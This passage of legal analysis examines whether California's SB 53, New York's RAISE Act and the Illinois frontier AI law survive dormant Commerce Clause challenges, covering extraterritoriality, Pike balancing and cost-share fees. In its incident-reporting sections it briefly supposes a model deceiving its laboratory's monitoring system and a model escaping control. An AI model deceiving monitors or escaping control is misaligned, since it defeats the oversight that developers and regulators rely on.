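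The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). The two sides then agreed to a final judgment, which the District of Minnesota entered in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison* (2025).

None of the three AI laws sets a price, so *Ellison* does not directly threaten them. But the panel also compared Minnesota's law to the one in *Edgar*, even though the manufacturers held Minnesota licenses. It seems that a company's link to the state was not enough to uphold the law when the sale took place elsewhere. A developer would try to extend that reasoning from prices to laboratory practices.

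Three months later, in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2025), Chief Judge Virginia Kendall of the Northern District of Illinois refused to block a very similar Illinois law and called *Ellison* a misreading of *Ross*. She reasoned that the old price cases were about protectionism, which Illinois had not practiced, and that the *Edgar* passage never had a majority behind it. She cited the Third Circuit's 2024 decision in *N.J. Staffing Alliance v. Fais*, which also held that a law's reach beyond the state does not invalidate it without protectionist intent or effect. But she acknowledged that the case was the inverse of *Ross*, because Illinois was regulating sales outside the state according to where the drugs ended up, whereas California had regulated sales inside the state according to how farmers elsewhere raised pigs. She also left open whether the Illinois law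 might fail on other grounds, such as due process.

The manufacturers appealed but had not yet filed their reply brief in late July 2026, according to an order in the Seventh Circuit's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026). That court would also hear an appeal in a federal challenge to the Illinois Act. Before *Ross*, it had twice struck down Indiana laws as extraterritorial. One of those cases, *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), concerned rules about how makers of e-cigarette liquid in other states ran their factories, which are similar to rules about how a laboratory in another state handles a model. Judge Kendall doubted that *Legato Vapors* is still sound. If the Seventh Circuit disagrees with her, Illinois will have the least freedom of the three states.

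California is in a better position because a federal appeal over SB 53 would go to the Ninth Circuit, which in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025) upheld a California rule with effects outside the state. The rule denies a license to run a cardroom, a small gambling house, to anyone who owns more than 1% of a casino business of a kind California bans, even if the casino is legal where it operates. The license holders argued that California was controlling their investments in other states. The court said California was setting terms for gambling businesses inside California, and that the effects elsewhere followed from that.

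In *Flynt*, the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether two of its older rulings against California survive *Ross*. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), California had required sellers who lived in the state to pay artists a royalty on resales, even on sales in New York. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), the state had told a medical-waste company to incinerate Californian waste even in states that allowed other methods. The court distinguished both cases because California had tried to regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. A developer challenging SB 53 would rely on these two cases more than on any others.

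The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has kept more of the old language. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*, gun manufacturers challenged a New York law that makes them liable for contributing to dangerous conditions in the state. The court, quoting *Healy*, still asked whether the law had the practical effect of controlling commerce entirely outside New York, as though *Ross* had changed little. New York won because each part of the law required some link to the state and the companies that sued all shipped guns or ammunition there. The Supreme Court's decision not to hear the case in June 2026, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rejects gunmakers' challenge to New York liability law* (2026), leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

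The gun case favors the RAISE Act, because section 1425 also requires a link to New York. A developer that sells models there would probably lose if it asked a court to strike down the whole act as extraterritorial. But the Second Circuit said that manufacturers could bring another challenge if New York applied the gun law to conduct wholly outside the state. A developer could likewise challenge the RAISE Act as applied to its own facts.

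### Training one model for California and another for everyone else

Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at Texas Law, argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that the result should be different for frontier AI than for pork. A farmer can build some larger pens for the California market and leave the others alone. But training a second frontier model to suit one state, he says, is a billion-dollar undertaking that takes months and vast amounts of data and computing power, and no laboratory can afford fifty versions. If a state makes a developer change its training, that therefore affects every user in the country, including people who cannot vote for that state's legislators. He concludes that Congress should regulate how companies develop models and that states should regulate how people use them.

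In a second essay, *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* in The Regulatory Review, Frazier adds that some state legislators have more or less admitted to governing people outside their states. For example, the New York sponsor of the RAISE Act spoke of keeping the city, state, country and world safe. Frazier calls this a "savior complex" and argues that good intentions do not extend a state's authority beyond its borders. He also concedes that judges and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution limits a state's reach and where that limit lies.

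Frazier is right that a developer cannot cheaply repeat the main training run for each state. After that run, though, it can, for example, fine-tune a separate version, filter certain answers for users in one state, or not offer the model there. Those steps help a developer comply with a rule about what a model may tell Californians, but not with a rule about what data went into the main training run.

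The legal part of the argument is weaker, because the pork producers made a similar one and lost. Processors cut up one pig and sell the pieces in many states, so a farmer cannot easily know which animals will feed Californians. Chief Justice John Roberts, who would have let the producers continue their case, thought Proposition 12 would affect farmers who never sold in California. But he reached that view under the balancing test, and he agreed that such effects did not automatically make a law invalid. An argument that a training rule did more damage than a pig-pen rule would likewise concern the size of the burden under that test.

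Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, find a further reason for doubt in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running gas stations in the state. The dormant Commerce Clause did not protect Exxon's preference for organizing its business nationally. A state's lawyers would argue that it doesn't protect a developer's preference for building one model for everyone either. The developer would reply that this is more than a preference, because nobody knows of an affordable alternative. That reply has some merit, although high cost does not make the alternatives impossible.

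In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law against sending sexual material to minors online, partly because websites had no way to exclude users in a particular state. Goldsmith and Volokh point out in their essay that companies now routinely locate users for advertising, fraud detection and legal compliance. Training costs could change too, so a court might hesitate to base a constitutional rule on what they are in 2026.

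The larger difficulty for Frazier is that none of the three laws prescribes how to train a model. When he wrote the second essay, in August 2025, the RAISE Act still banned deploying unreasonably risky models, and a developer might have had to retrain a model to comply. New York has since removed that ban. In the other essay, Frazier says states should be encouraged to adopt disclosure obligations in specific contexts. He might not accept disclosure requirements as broad as those in the three laws, but his main argument no longer describes the laws that passed.

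The sponsor's remark about the world probably makes no difference either. Under *Ross* and the cases that follow it, the question is whether a state meant to favor its own businesses, and wanting to protect people outside the state as well as constituents does not show that intent.

### The duties one by one

Proposition 12 governs what merchants may sell in California, and the rule in *Flynt* governs who may run a cardroom there. Both set terms that a business accepts in order to sell or operate in the state. Much of SB 53, by contrast, orders frontier developers to publish, report and comply without mentioning sales in California. New York's section 1425 and the disclosure-statement rules in New York and Illinois are closer to Proposition 12. This difference in drafting may not matter much for a developer that sells in California, because a court could treat those sales as the reason it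 owes the duties, but it matters a great deal for a developer that doesn't sell there.

A duty to publish documents is the easiest for a state to defend. A company in Texas may write its safety framework and transparency reports there, about work done in Texas, but it can post the same documents to comply with all three states' laws without changing its training.

The closest precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (2025), from the Central District of California. The law at issue, SB 261, is a companion to the climate-disclosure law SB 253 and requires companies that do business in California and have more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, claimed that California wanted to shame companies into cutting emissions nationwide. Judge Otis Wright dismissed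 the extraterritoriality claim, finding that the law treated Californian and outside companies alike, did not try to regulate transactions wholly outside the state, and merely required disclosure. On a related claim, he observed that a company could avoid liability by publishing the report, even if it did not reduce its emissions.

A developer could object that safety disclosures also create pressure, because customers and journalists will compare its published thresholds for dangerous capabilities with those of its competitors, and it may change its testing in response. Under Judge Wright's reasoning, that pressure would not matter because it would come from the public. But his ruling has limits as a precedent. It binds no other court, he gave the Chamber permission to try again, and the Chamber's separate free-speech claim continued. SB 261 also covers only companies that do business in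 California, a condition that SB 53 lacks.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make the opposite point in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a paper for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They note that a developer cannot limit its disclosures to risks in one state. That is true, but publication is not extraterritorial in the sense that survives *Ross*, because describing risks in other states does not control conduct there.

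**Reporting an incident** requires more of the developer, which has to investigate quickly and disclose information it might have preferred to keep private. For example, the Seattle company that sells a model in New York has to tell New York when the same model deceives the monitoring system in its Oregon laboratory, but the law does not require the laboratory to shut the model down or repair it. New York can also argue that the model's behavior in Oregon is evidence of the risk to its users in New York, much as a car sold in New York may have the same faulty brakes as one that crashed in Ohio. A court would probably uphold the duty on those facts.

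The state's case is weaker if the model has no users there. California could still argue that a model that escapes control in Oregon might harm Californians. In *Daniels Sharpsmart*, by contrast, the judges saw nothing to suggest that burning or not burning the waste elsewhere would affect California. But if possible harm were enough, any state could demand reports from any laboratory in the country, and the footnote about people "with no connection to the State" would have little effect in this field. A company with no business in California would have a good chance of defeating such a demand in court.

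**Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks** comes closer to regulating development itself. A developer in Austin might promise in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before its own staff use it. If it then skipped the test, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for something the company failed to do in Texas.

California would say it is holding the company to a public promise, as it does when it punishes false advertising. Frazier accepts that states may police deception. But the duty is wider than a ban on deception, because a company that openly announced it was ignoring its framework would still be breaking the law. The company also can't avoid the duty by publishing no framework. So SB 53 gives legal force to rules about conduct in Austin, but the company chooses those rules. It decides what tests to promise and can amend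 the framework later if it publishes the change with a justification.

That should be enough where the company sells the model to Californians. In *Ross*, the Court refused to strike down Proposition 12 for its effects in other states, even though California itself had decided how much room pigs in those states needed. A state that lets the company write the standard requires less than that. *Daniels Sharpsmart* would be a better precedent for the developer if the broken promise concerned a model that never left Texas.

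The yearly Illinois audit raises a similar but more tangible problem, because the auditor would most likely work at an office in Seattle or San Francisco. The company must also pay for the audit and cooperate with it, which demands more than publishing a document it already has. If *Legato Vapors* remains good law, a developer could compare the audit to Indiana's rules for factories. Illinois would answer that the audit examines compliance and does not prescribe how to build anything.

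**Reporting on internal use in another state** is the duty most exposed to legal challenge. Suppose a company sells one model to Californians and keeps a stronger one in its Oregon laboratory, where researchers use it to write code. The company's regular summaries to California under SB 53 would have to cover any assessment of the risks from the stronger model. The company has a connection to California through its sales there, but the stronger model has none, because no Californian has bought or used it.

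*Sam Francis* suggests that this may not be enough, since the sellers in that case lived in California and still owed no royalty on sales elsewhere. In *Flynt*, the Ninth Circuit mentioned both kinds of connection. The license holders ran cardrooms in California, and the law most directly regulated a California license. A developer that does business in California but has its unreleased model in Oregon has only the first kind.

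Still, California has a respectable defense. Unlike a royalty, which changes the terms of a sale, a confidential summary leaves the researchers in Oregon free to use the model as before. This provision requires the company only to pass on a summary of any assessment that exists, not to make one. A model capable of serious cyberattacks could also harm Californians from a server in Oregon. California would probably win, but that is less certain than it would be for any duty tied to a model on the market. New York avoids much of this problem because section 1425 excludes models with no link to the state.

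**An order to train differently** would be a different case. None of the three states has issued one, but the idea is plausible. CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court finds them safe. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so such an order from a Florida court would halt work in California.

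The wording of such an order would matter a lot. If California said that nobody may train a frontier model on certain data about viruses, and enforced this against a Texas company with no business in California, it would be directly regulating conduct wholly in Texas. The *Edgar* footnote seems to describe that situation. If California instead said that nobody may *sell* a model in California that was trained on such data, the law would look like Proposition 12. The Texas company would have to give up a huge market or change the model for everyone. Frazier's point about indivisible training would be strongest here as a policy argument, but under *Ross* that choice would not make the law extraterritorial. The company would need to show that the burden was clearly excessive, or rely on another part of the Constitution.

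### Can a developer leave?

In discussing the burden on commerce, four justices in *Ross* relied on pork producers' freedom to choose. Goldsmith and Volokh recount the three options those justices listed: a producer could give all its pigs more room, keep the pork it sold in California separate, or stop selling there. The unanimous part of the ruling, about effects in other states, did not depend on producers being able to leave the California market. A developer therefore cannot defeat a state law merely by showing that leaving the state's market is difficult.

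Withdrawing from New York is fairly practical for a developer that runs its model on its own servers. It can refuse customers with a New York address, block connections that appear to come from New York, and forbid business customers from offering the model there. Some people will get around the block, but nobody expects a pork producer that stops selling in a state to keep travelers from bringing its pork in.

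The word "operating" in New York's law creates a problem for the Colorado company that blocks New Yorkers. Its model may still arguably be operating in New York if a business customer in Chicago has built it into a product and sold that product in New York. This resembles the example that Minnesota conceded in *Ellison*, in which a Colorado manufacturer sold a drug to a New Jersey distributor and the drug ended up in Minnesota. The important difference is that New York would be requiring documents and reports, while Minnesota was limiting the drug's price.

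The Colorado company could then argue that it has no connection to New York and has done what it reasonably could to avoid one. Its case would be much stronger than that of the gun manufacturers, who shipped their products into the state themselves. New York would reply that the company sold to a firm with customers across the country and could have written a stricter contract. If the contract did forbid sales in New York and the Chicago firm ignored it, the state would have very little left to argue. Goldsmith and Volokh defend state internet laws, at least when the law excuses a company that makes reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out of the state. If New York's new state office wrote a similar excuse into its rules, it would remove one of the strongest constitutional objections to the RAISE Act.

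A developer that withdraws from California still fits SB 53's definition of a frontier developer. If courts read the law literally, withdrawing would not release the developer from its duties, and California would be regulating developers with no connection to the state. A court could easily avoid that result by applying California's presumption against extraterritoriality and holding that the legislature never meant to cover such a company. The court would then not have to decide whether the Constitution would have allowed it.

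A developer that has already published its model's weights can close its accounts in New York and rewrite its license, but it cannot take back the copies that people there have downloaded.

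## Do the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily?

Even a state law that does not reach too far can violate the dormant Commerce Clause if it favors local businesses or burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps the state. Neither objection is likely to defeat any of the three AI laws as a whole. New York's exemption for its own universities is more vulnerable to challenge, as are the shares of their regulators' costs that New York and Illinois charge developers, which could be a problem if the states calculate them badly.

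### Do the laws favor local companies?

Courts usually strike down a state law that clearly discriminates against out-of-state interests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), the state can save such a law only by showing that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable, even-handed alternative exists. Few critics of state AI laws accuse them of discriminating in this way. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* found that none of the significant state AI laws it considered treated local and outside interests differently.

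The revenue threshold is the most obvious feature to examine for hidden favoritism toward in-state companies. Most of the duties, and all of the civil penalties, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois have few such developers, if any, so nearly all the companies subject to these provisions will be based elsewhere.

*Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) is a good answer to that complaint. Maryland had no oil producers or refiners, so its ban on producer-owned gas stations hurt only outside companies. The Supreme Court still found no discrimination, because outside retailers that didn't produce oil could compete in Maryland on the same terms as local ones. Similarly, small developers fall below the AI threshold whether they are in Texas or Brooklyn.

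A threshold can still discriminate if a state sets it to favor its own companies. In *Family Winemakers v. Jenkins* (2010), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that gave wineries better ways to sell their wine if they produced no more than 30,000 gallons a year. Every winery in Massachusetts was under that limit. To use this case against New York, a challenger would need to identify local developers that compete with the large ones and benefit from being below the $500 million threshold, and would ideally have evidence that legislators had them in mind. New York copied its figure from California, where it covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all based in California.

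New York's exemption for academic research at its own universities is harder to defend because it openly discriminates against those in other states. Nonprofit status would not prevent a New Jersey university from challenging it. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favored charities serving mainly Maine residents. New York's exemption could also save universities money. Several large ones have revenue well above $500 million, and without the exemption they would owe a share of the regulator's costs if they trained a frontier model and made it available in New York.

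New York would struggle to explain why research in Princeton is riskier than research in Manhattan, but a commercial developer would gain little from that argument. Such a developer doesn't obviously compete with universities, and the act has a severability clause, so a court could remove or widen the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force.

### How the justices divided over Pike balancing

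An even-handed law faces a gentler test, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). If the law serves a legitimate local purpose and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, it stands unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". How much burden a court will tolerate depends on how important the local interest is and whether the state could protect it with less effect on other states. In *Pike*, Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them just across the border in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that the crates would carry the state's name, which would have required a packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company.

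In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the justices disagreed about whether the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and whether judges can weigh an economic burden against a moral benefit.

| Justices | Substantial burden alleged? | Can judges do the weighing? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold Proposition 12 |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold Proposition 12 |
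| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in some cases | Uphold Proposition 12 |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the producers continue |

Five justices therefore thought the burden was substantial, and six thought courts should keep the test, yet the producers lost. The four who saw no substantial burden pointed to the producers' options, including leaving the California market. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, describes this minority view as the Court's conclusion, as do Perault and Ramaswamy.

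It may bind lower courts anyway. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), they are supposed to follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result when no opinion has a majority. Paul Mezzina, one of the appellate lawyers interviewed in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, points out that a trial judge might therefore have to apply a view of burdens that five justices rejected.

The Congressional Research Service goes further and concludes that future challengers will need to allege discrimination before a court weighs a law's burdens against its benefits. That seems too strong, given that six justices declined to abandon the balancing test. Challengers do still have to get past a first step, though, and Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant* explains that four justices would require proof of a substantial burden before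 any balancing.

Arnold & Porter suggests that a challenger's best chance is to show a burden that it cannot avoid by leaving the state or making a separate product for it, that it cannot pass on to customers, or that falls harder on consumers in other states. A company that sells access through its own servers would have trouble showing any of these. It can block a state's users, it does not need a separate model to publish a report, and it has no reason to charge customers in Ohio more than customers in New York. The memo considers a Pike claim relatively unlikely to succeed where a company can restrict its service by the user's location (geofencing).

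Mezzina thinks courts really look for red flags, such as very disruptive burdens or far-fetched benefits. His example is an Iowa ban on 65-foot trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads onto smaller trucks at the border. The evidence showed the long trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

### The Andreessen Horowitz argument

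Perault and Ramaswamy make the fullest case that state AI laws fail this test. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and so has a stake in the outcome. They wrote in September 2025, before any of the three laws was in its present form, and mainly criticized AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, and an earlier version of the RAISE Act.

They argue that the costs of audits, testing protocols and disclosures hurt startups most, because a large company already has hundreds of lawyers and a startup may have none. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. They also warn that a developer that has to write about catastrophes may neglect more routine safety problems, and that an assessment that lists only risks may discourage it from releasing something useful.

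They doubt that the benefits are real, because they see no clear evidence that the procedures the laws require make AI safer. A malicious developer could follow every procedure and still release something harmful.

Finally, they argue that a developer cannot escape a state's law by raising prices or leaving the state. Many AI products are free, so there is no price to raise. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot control where others use them, and people can easily ignore a license that forbids use in New York. Arnold & Porter is less sure how courts would treat this argument. Judges might see giving a model away as just a business method, which the Constitution doesn't protect, or they might accept that the developer has nobody to pass its costs to.

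The argument about startups is now much weaker, because the heaviest duties and the civil penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Most startups are exempt from the lighter duties too, because they will never train a model with 10^26 operations. The comparison with the European privacy law is also weak, because that law has no comparable revenue threshold.

The argument about open weights has lost some force too. Perault and Ramaswamy feared that the earlier RAISE Act could let New York stop a developer in Washington State from releasing a model. Now the developer would have to give New York documents and, if it is large, pay a share of the regulator's costs. It still can't easily withdraw from New York, so it could pass Arnold & Porter's first test, but it would then have to show that the paperwork is a substantial burden.

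New York's amendment, however, strengthened their argument about benefits. When they complained that RAISE contained no provision that increased protection against unsafe AI, the bill still banned unreasonably risky models. The amendment removed that ban, which leaves RAISE much closer to the pure procedure they described.

### The defenders' answer

Supporters of the laws say the possible harm is enormous and the duties are light. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. He says that assessing catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents "isn't a burden on innovation" and that the public already expects the same of other high-impact industries.

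They can also point to what developers already do. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act state that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror industry practice, while stricter bills failed. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois Act. Their approval is some evidence that they can bear the burden, but not that a competitor with $600 million in revenue can. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their rivals will find harder to follow.

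If developers already do what the law requires, the law adds little burden but also seems to achieve little. New York's findings offer one response to this objection, which is that not every developer publishes enough and what they publish is inconsistent. A state can also argue that a company may abandon a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, whereas these laws would require it to publish and justify the change.

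A harder problem for the states is that the benefits that count under Pike are *local*. Suppose, for illustration, that the Illinois Act costs ten developers $5 million a year each. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so its share of a $1 billion disaster spread evenly across the country would be $40 million. The law would have to prevent more than one such disaster every year to be worth $50 million to Illinois. If the disaster instead killed 1,000 people, the loss would be $13 billion at roughly $13 million per life, about the figure US agencies use. Illinois's share would be $520 million, so preventing one such disaster every ten years would be enough.

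Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, or how much disclosure reduces the risk. That uncertainty helps the states, because the challenger has to prove that the burden is *clearly* excessive, and the word "putative" means that the state's benefits can be expected rather than demonstrated. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess a legislature about safety unless the evidence shows that the danger is imaginary, as it did with Iowa's trailers.

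### What compliance costs

There is also little published evidence on the burden the laws impose. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, has published two relevant pieces, but neither estimates the cost of the frontier laws.

AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports an estimate of the cost of California's privacy risk assessments. The calculation used a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers to get a cost per business, then multiplied that by low, medium and high guesses at how many businesses the rules would cover. The first-year totals were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and they differ mostly because of the number of businesses. The frontier laws cover only a handful of developers, so these totals are almost no help in estimating what those laws would cost, though the method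 could be reused.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, estimated that AB 1018 would cost a company between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. He got the figures by asking four large language models, which is a quick way to find a plausible range but would be weak evidence in court. Even if the top figure applied to the frontier laws, it would come to $600,000 a year, or 0.12% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that the laws class as large.

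The two Andreessen Horowitz writers have since conceded, in *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), that judges have almost no systematic data on either costs or benefits. They also ask whether costs become "clearly excessive" at $3 or $4 for every $1 of benefit, if $2 is not enough. They want legislatures to publish estimates with each bill and companies to report their compliance costs anonymously. Those proposals are sensible, but until someone adopts them, the missing data mostly hurts challengers, who have the burden of proof.

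Frazier (2026), a critic of state AI laws, also seems to think the dormant Commerce Clause is a weak basis for challenging them. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, he accepts that *Ross* made such arguments less compelling. He proposes a separate rule against state laws that close off national markets, split up a subject that needs one national rule, or get in the way of federal policy. He draws this rule from older decisions but acknowledges that they have never applied it under that name.

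### Can one company obey all three laws?

States sometimes impose incompatible rules. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A driver traveling between the two states had to stop and change mudguards to obey both rules, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Ross* did not settle how courts should treat such conflicts.

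The AI laws have no such conflict. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that one of its models has deceived its monitoring system in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, while California allows 15 days. The developer can meet every deadline by sending the same report to all three states on Wednesday, because California doesn't require it to wait.

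The frameworks and transparency reports are also compatible. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes California's and New York's requirements for both documents as identical. Illinois differs slightly. It requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, and the Illinois General Assembly's text omits New York's requirement that a framework describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A detailed framework and a machine-readable summary would satisfy all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* concludes that the three laws have in effect created a national standard.

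The main burden is duplicated compliance work. A large developer has to maintain separate filings in New York and Illinois, send reports to several agencies and pay for the Illinois audit. If it breaks a promise in its framework, all three states could seek penalties for the same breach, up to $1 million each for a first violation and a combined $7 million for a later one. But a court hearing a challenge to the Illinois Act would probably consider the burden Illinois adds, rather than the combined burden of all three laws. For a company that already complies with the other two, the added burden is mainly the audit, the cost share and some extra filing.

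The laws could conflict later. New York's office can require additional reports and publications, and the other states might not require the same ones. The three laws also let a developer follow a federal standard instead of certain state duties, if the state recognizes that standard as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois will recognize a standard only if it includes independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits might therefore replace incident reports in California and New York but not in Illinois.

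The New York and Illinois laws already address one possible conflict with other states' laws. Both allow redactions needed to comply with any state's law, so a developer could leave information out of its framework or transparency report if another state made publishing it illegal.

### The internet cases

Courts once suspected that any state rule about the internet would conflict with every other state's. That suspicion was a large part of why a federal court blocked New York's law against sending minors sexual material online in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). The judge compared the internet to the railroads and concluded that it needed a single set of national rules.

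Other courts soon found exceptions. In *State v. Heckel* (2001), Washington State sued an Oregon man for sending junk email with misleading subject lines. He argued that he could not know which recipients lived in Washington. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the law because the only burden it placed on him was to be truthful, which he could do in every email without breaking any other state's rules.

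But the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, agreed with much of *Pataki* in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003). It held that Vermont could not apply a similar law to websites, and thought courts would likely come to treat the internet as needing one uniform rule.

That has not happened, partly because companies learned to locate their users. Mezzina gives the example of a California case about captions for deaf viewers on CNN's website. CNN argued that California was regulating the whole internet, and the state answered that CNN could add captions only for visitors from California. The Ninth Circuit accepted the state's reasoning in 2014, at an early stage of the case. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages, and acknowledged how much the internet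 had changed since the Court's decisions in the 1990s.

The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* uses these changes to argue that most state AI laws would survive Pike balancing. AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' laws, so a state rule need not change the product everywhere. This argument is persuasive for rules about what a model may do for users in a particular state, although *Paxton* was a free speech case and decided no question about commerce.

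The essay is less convincing when it says state AI laws do not try to regulate conduct wholly outside the state, because SB 53, read literally, does. Locating users also doesn't help much with a safety framework, because anyone in the world can read it once a company publishes it.

*Heckel* is the better precedent for that kind of duty. The New York law in *Pataki* could have forced a website to remove lawful material, which adults in every other state would then have lost too. When a developer publishes a framework to comply with New York law, users in Ohio lose nothing and can read it too. A challenger in New York would still cite *Dean*, but would have to explain how an extra document harms the national market.

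### Charging developers for their own regulation

New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the laws. Courts treat such charges differently from other duties. *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977) requires a state tax on interstate business to fall on an activity with a substantial connection to the state, be fairly apportioned among states, not discriminate against interstate commerce, and be fairly related to what the state provides. In *Northwest Airlines v. County of Kent* (1994), the Supreme Court asked whether a fee fairly approximates the payer's use of a service, is not excessive, and does not discriminate against interstate commerce.

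The cost shares look more like fees than taxes, since they are meant to cover the regulators' expenses rather than raise general revenue. The distinction could affect where a developer sues, because the federal Tax Injunction Act keeps most challenges to state taxes out of federal court.

States have long been able to charge for supervision. In *Patapsco Guano v. Board of Agriculture* (1898), the Supreme Court upheld North Carolina's charge of 25 cents a ton for inspecting fertilizer, including fertilizer from other states. Frazier recounts that the Court also let states charge for the upkeep of highways and set higher fees for vehicles likely to cause more wear. A developer that sells to New Yorkers therefore has little chance of avoiding the charge altogether, but it could have a good argument that the amount is too high.

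Like the RAISE Act, the Illinois Act gives no formula for dividing the costs. Suppose New York's office costs $6 million a year and only two developers owe a share. Company A has $50 billion in worldwide revenue, including $100 million from New York. Company B has $5 billion, including $500 million from New York.

| Method | Company A pays | Company B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3 million | $3 million |
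| By worldwide revenue | $5.45 million | $0.55 million |
| By New York revenue | $1 million | $5 million |

Worldwide revenue would be the riskiest basis for the charge. Company A would pay about ten times as much as Company B despite doing a fifth as much business in New York. Courts often test a charge by imagining that every state adopted it. If all fifty did, a national company would pay fifty times on the same revenue, while a company that operated in one state would pay once. New York could reply that there would then be fifty offices to pay for, but it would have to show that a company's worldwide revenue is related to the work of supervising it.

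Equal shares are easier to defend but still carry some legal risk. In *American Trucking Associations v. Scheiner* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's flat charges on trucks because trucks from other states drove fewer miles there and so paid about five times as much per mile. In *American Trucking Associations v. Michigan Public Service Commission* (2005), the Court upheld a flat $100 fee on trucks that made deliveries between points within Michigan. Selling AI from Seattle to New York is more like the interstate trucking in *Scheiner*. But an incident report takes about as long to read whether the developer has a thousand customers in New York or a million, so equal shares may fairly reflect what each developer costs the office.

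Dividing the costs according to New York revenue would be the safest method under the apportionment rule, but a company that develops a model in Manhattan and sells it only elsewhere might have no New York revenue. It would then pay nothing for the office that has to supervise it.

Illinois's law has an additional problem because it charges each large developer a share of the current year's costs and of any deficit from earlier years. A company that first offers a model in Illinois in 2030 could have to help pay for the state's supervision of its competitors in 2028. That charge is hard to describe as a fair approximation of what the newcomer has cost the state, though it isn't discriminatory, because a new company from Chicago would owe the same.

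## What has been challenged so far, and could Congress settle the matter?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have asked a court to strike down SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act. The federal government and xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, have challenged other state AI laws instead. Congress could end most of the Commerce Clause dispute by passing a statute, but it has not done so.

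### The federal plan to sue states

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department's lawyers can base their challenges on the Commerce Clause, conflict with federal law, or any other legal theory, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues' *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

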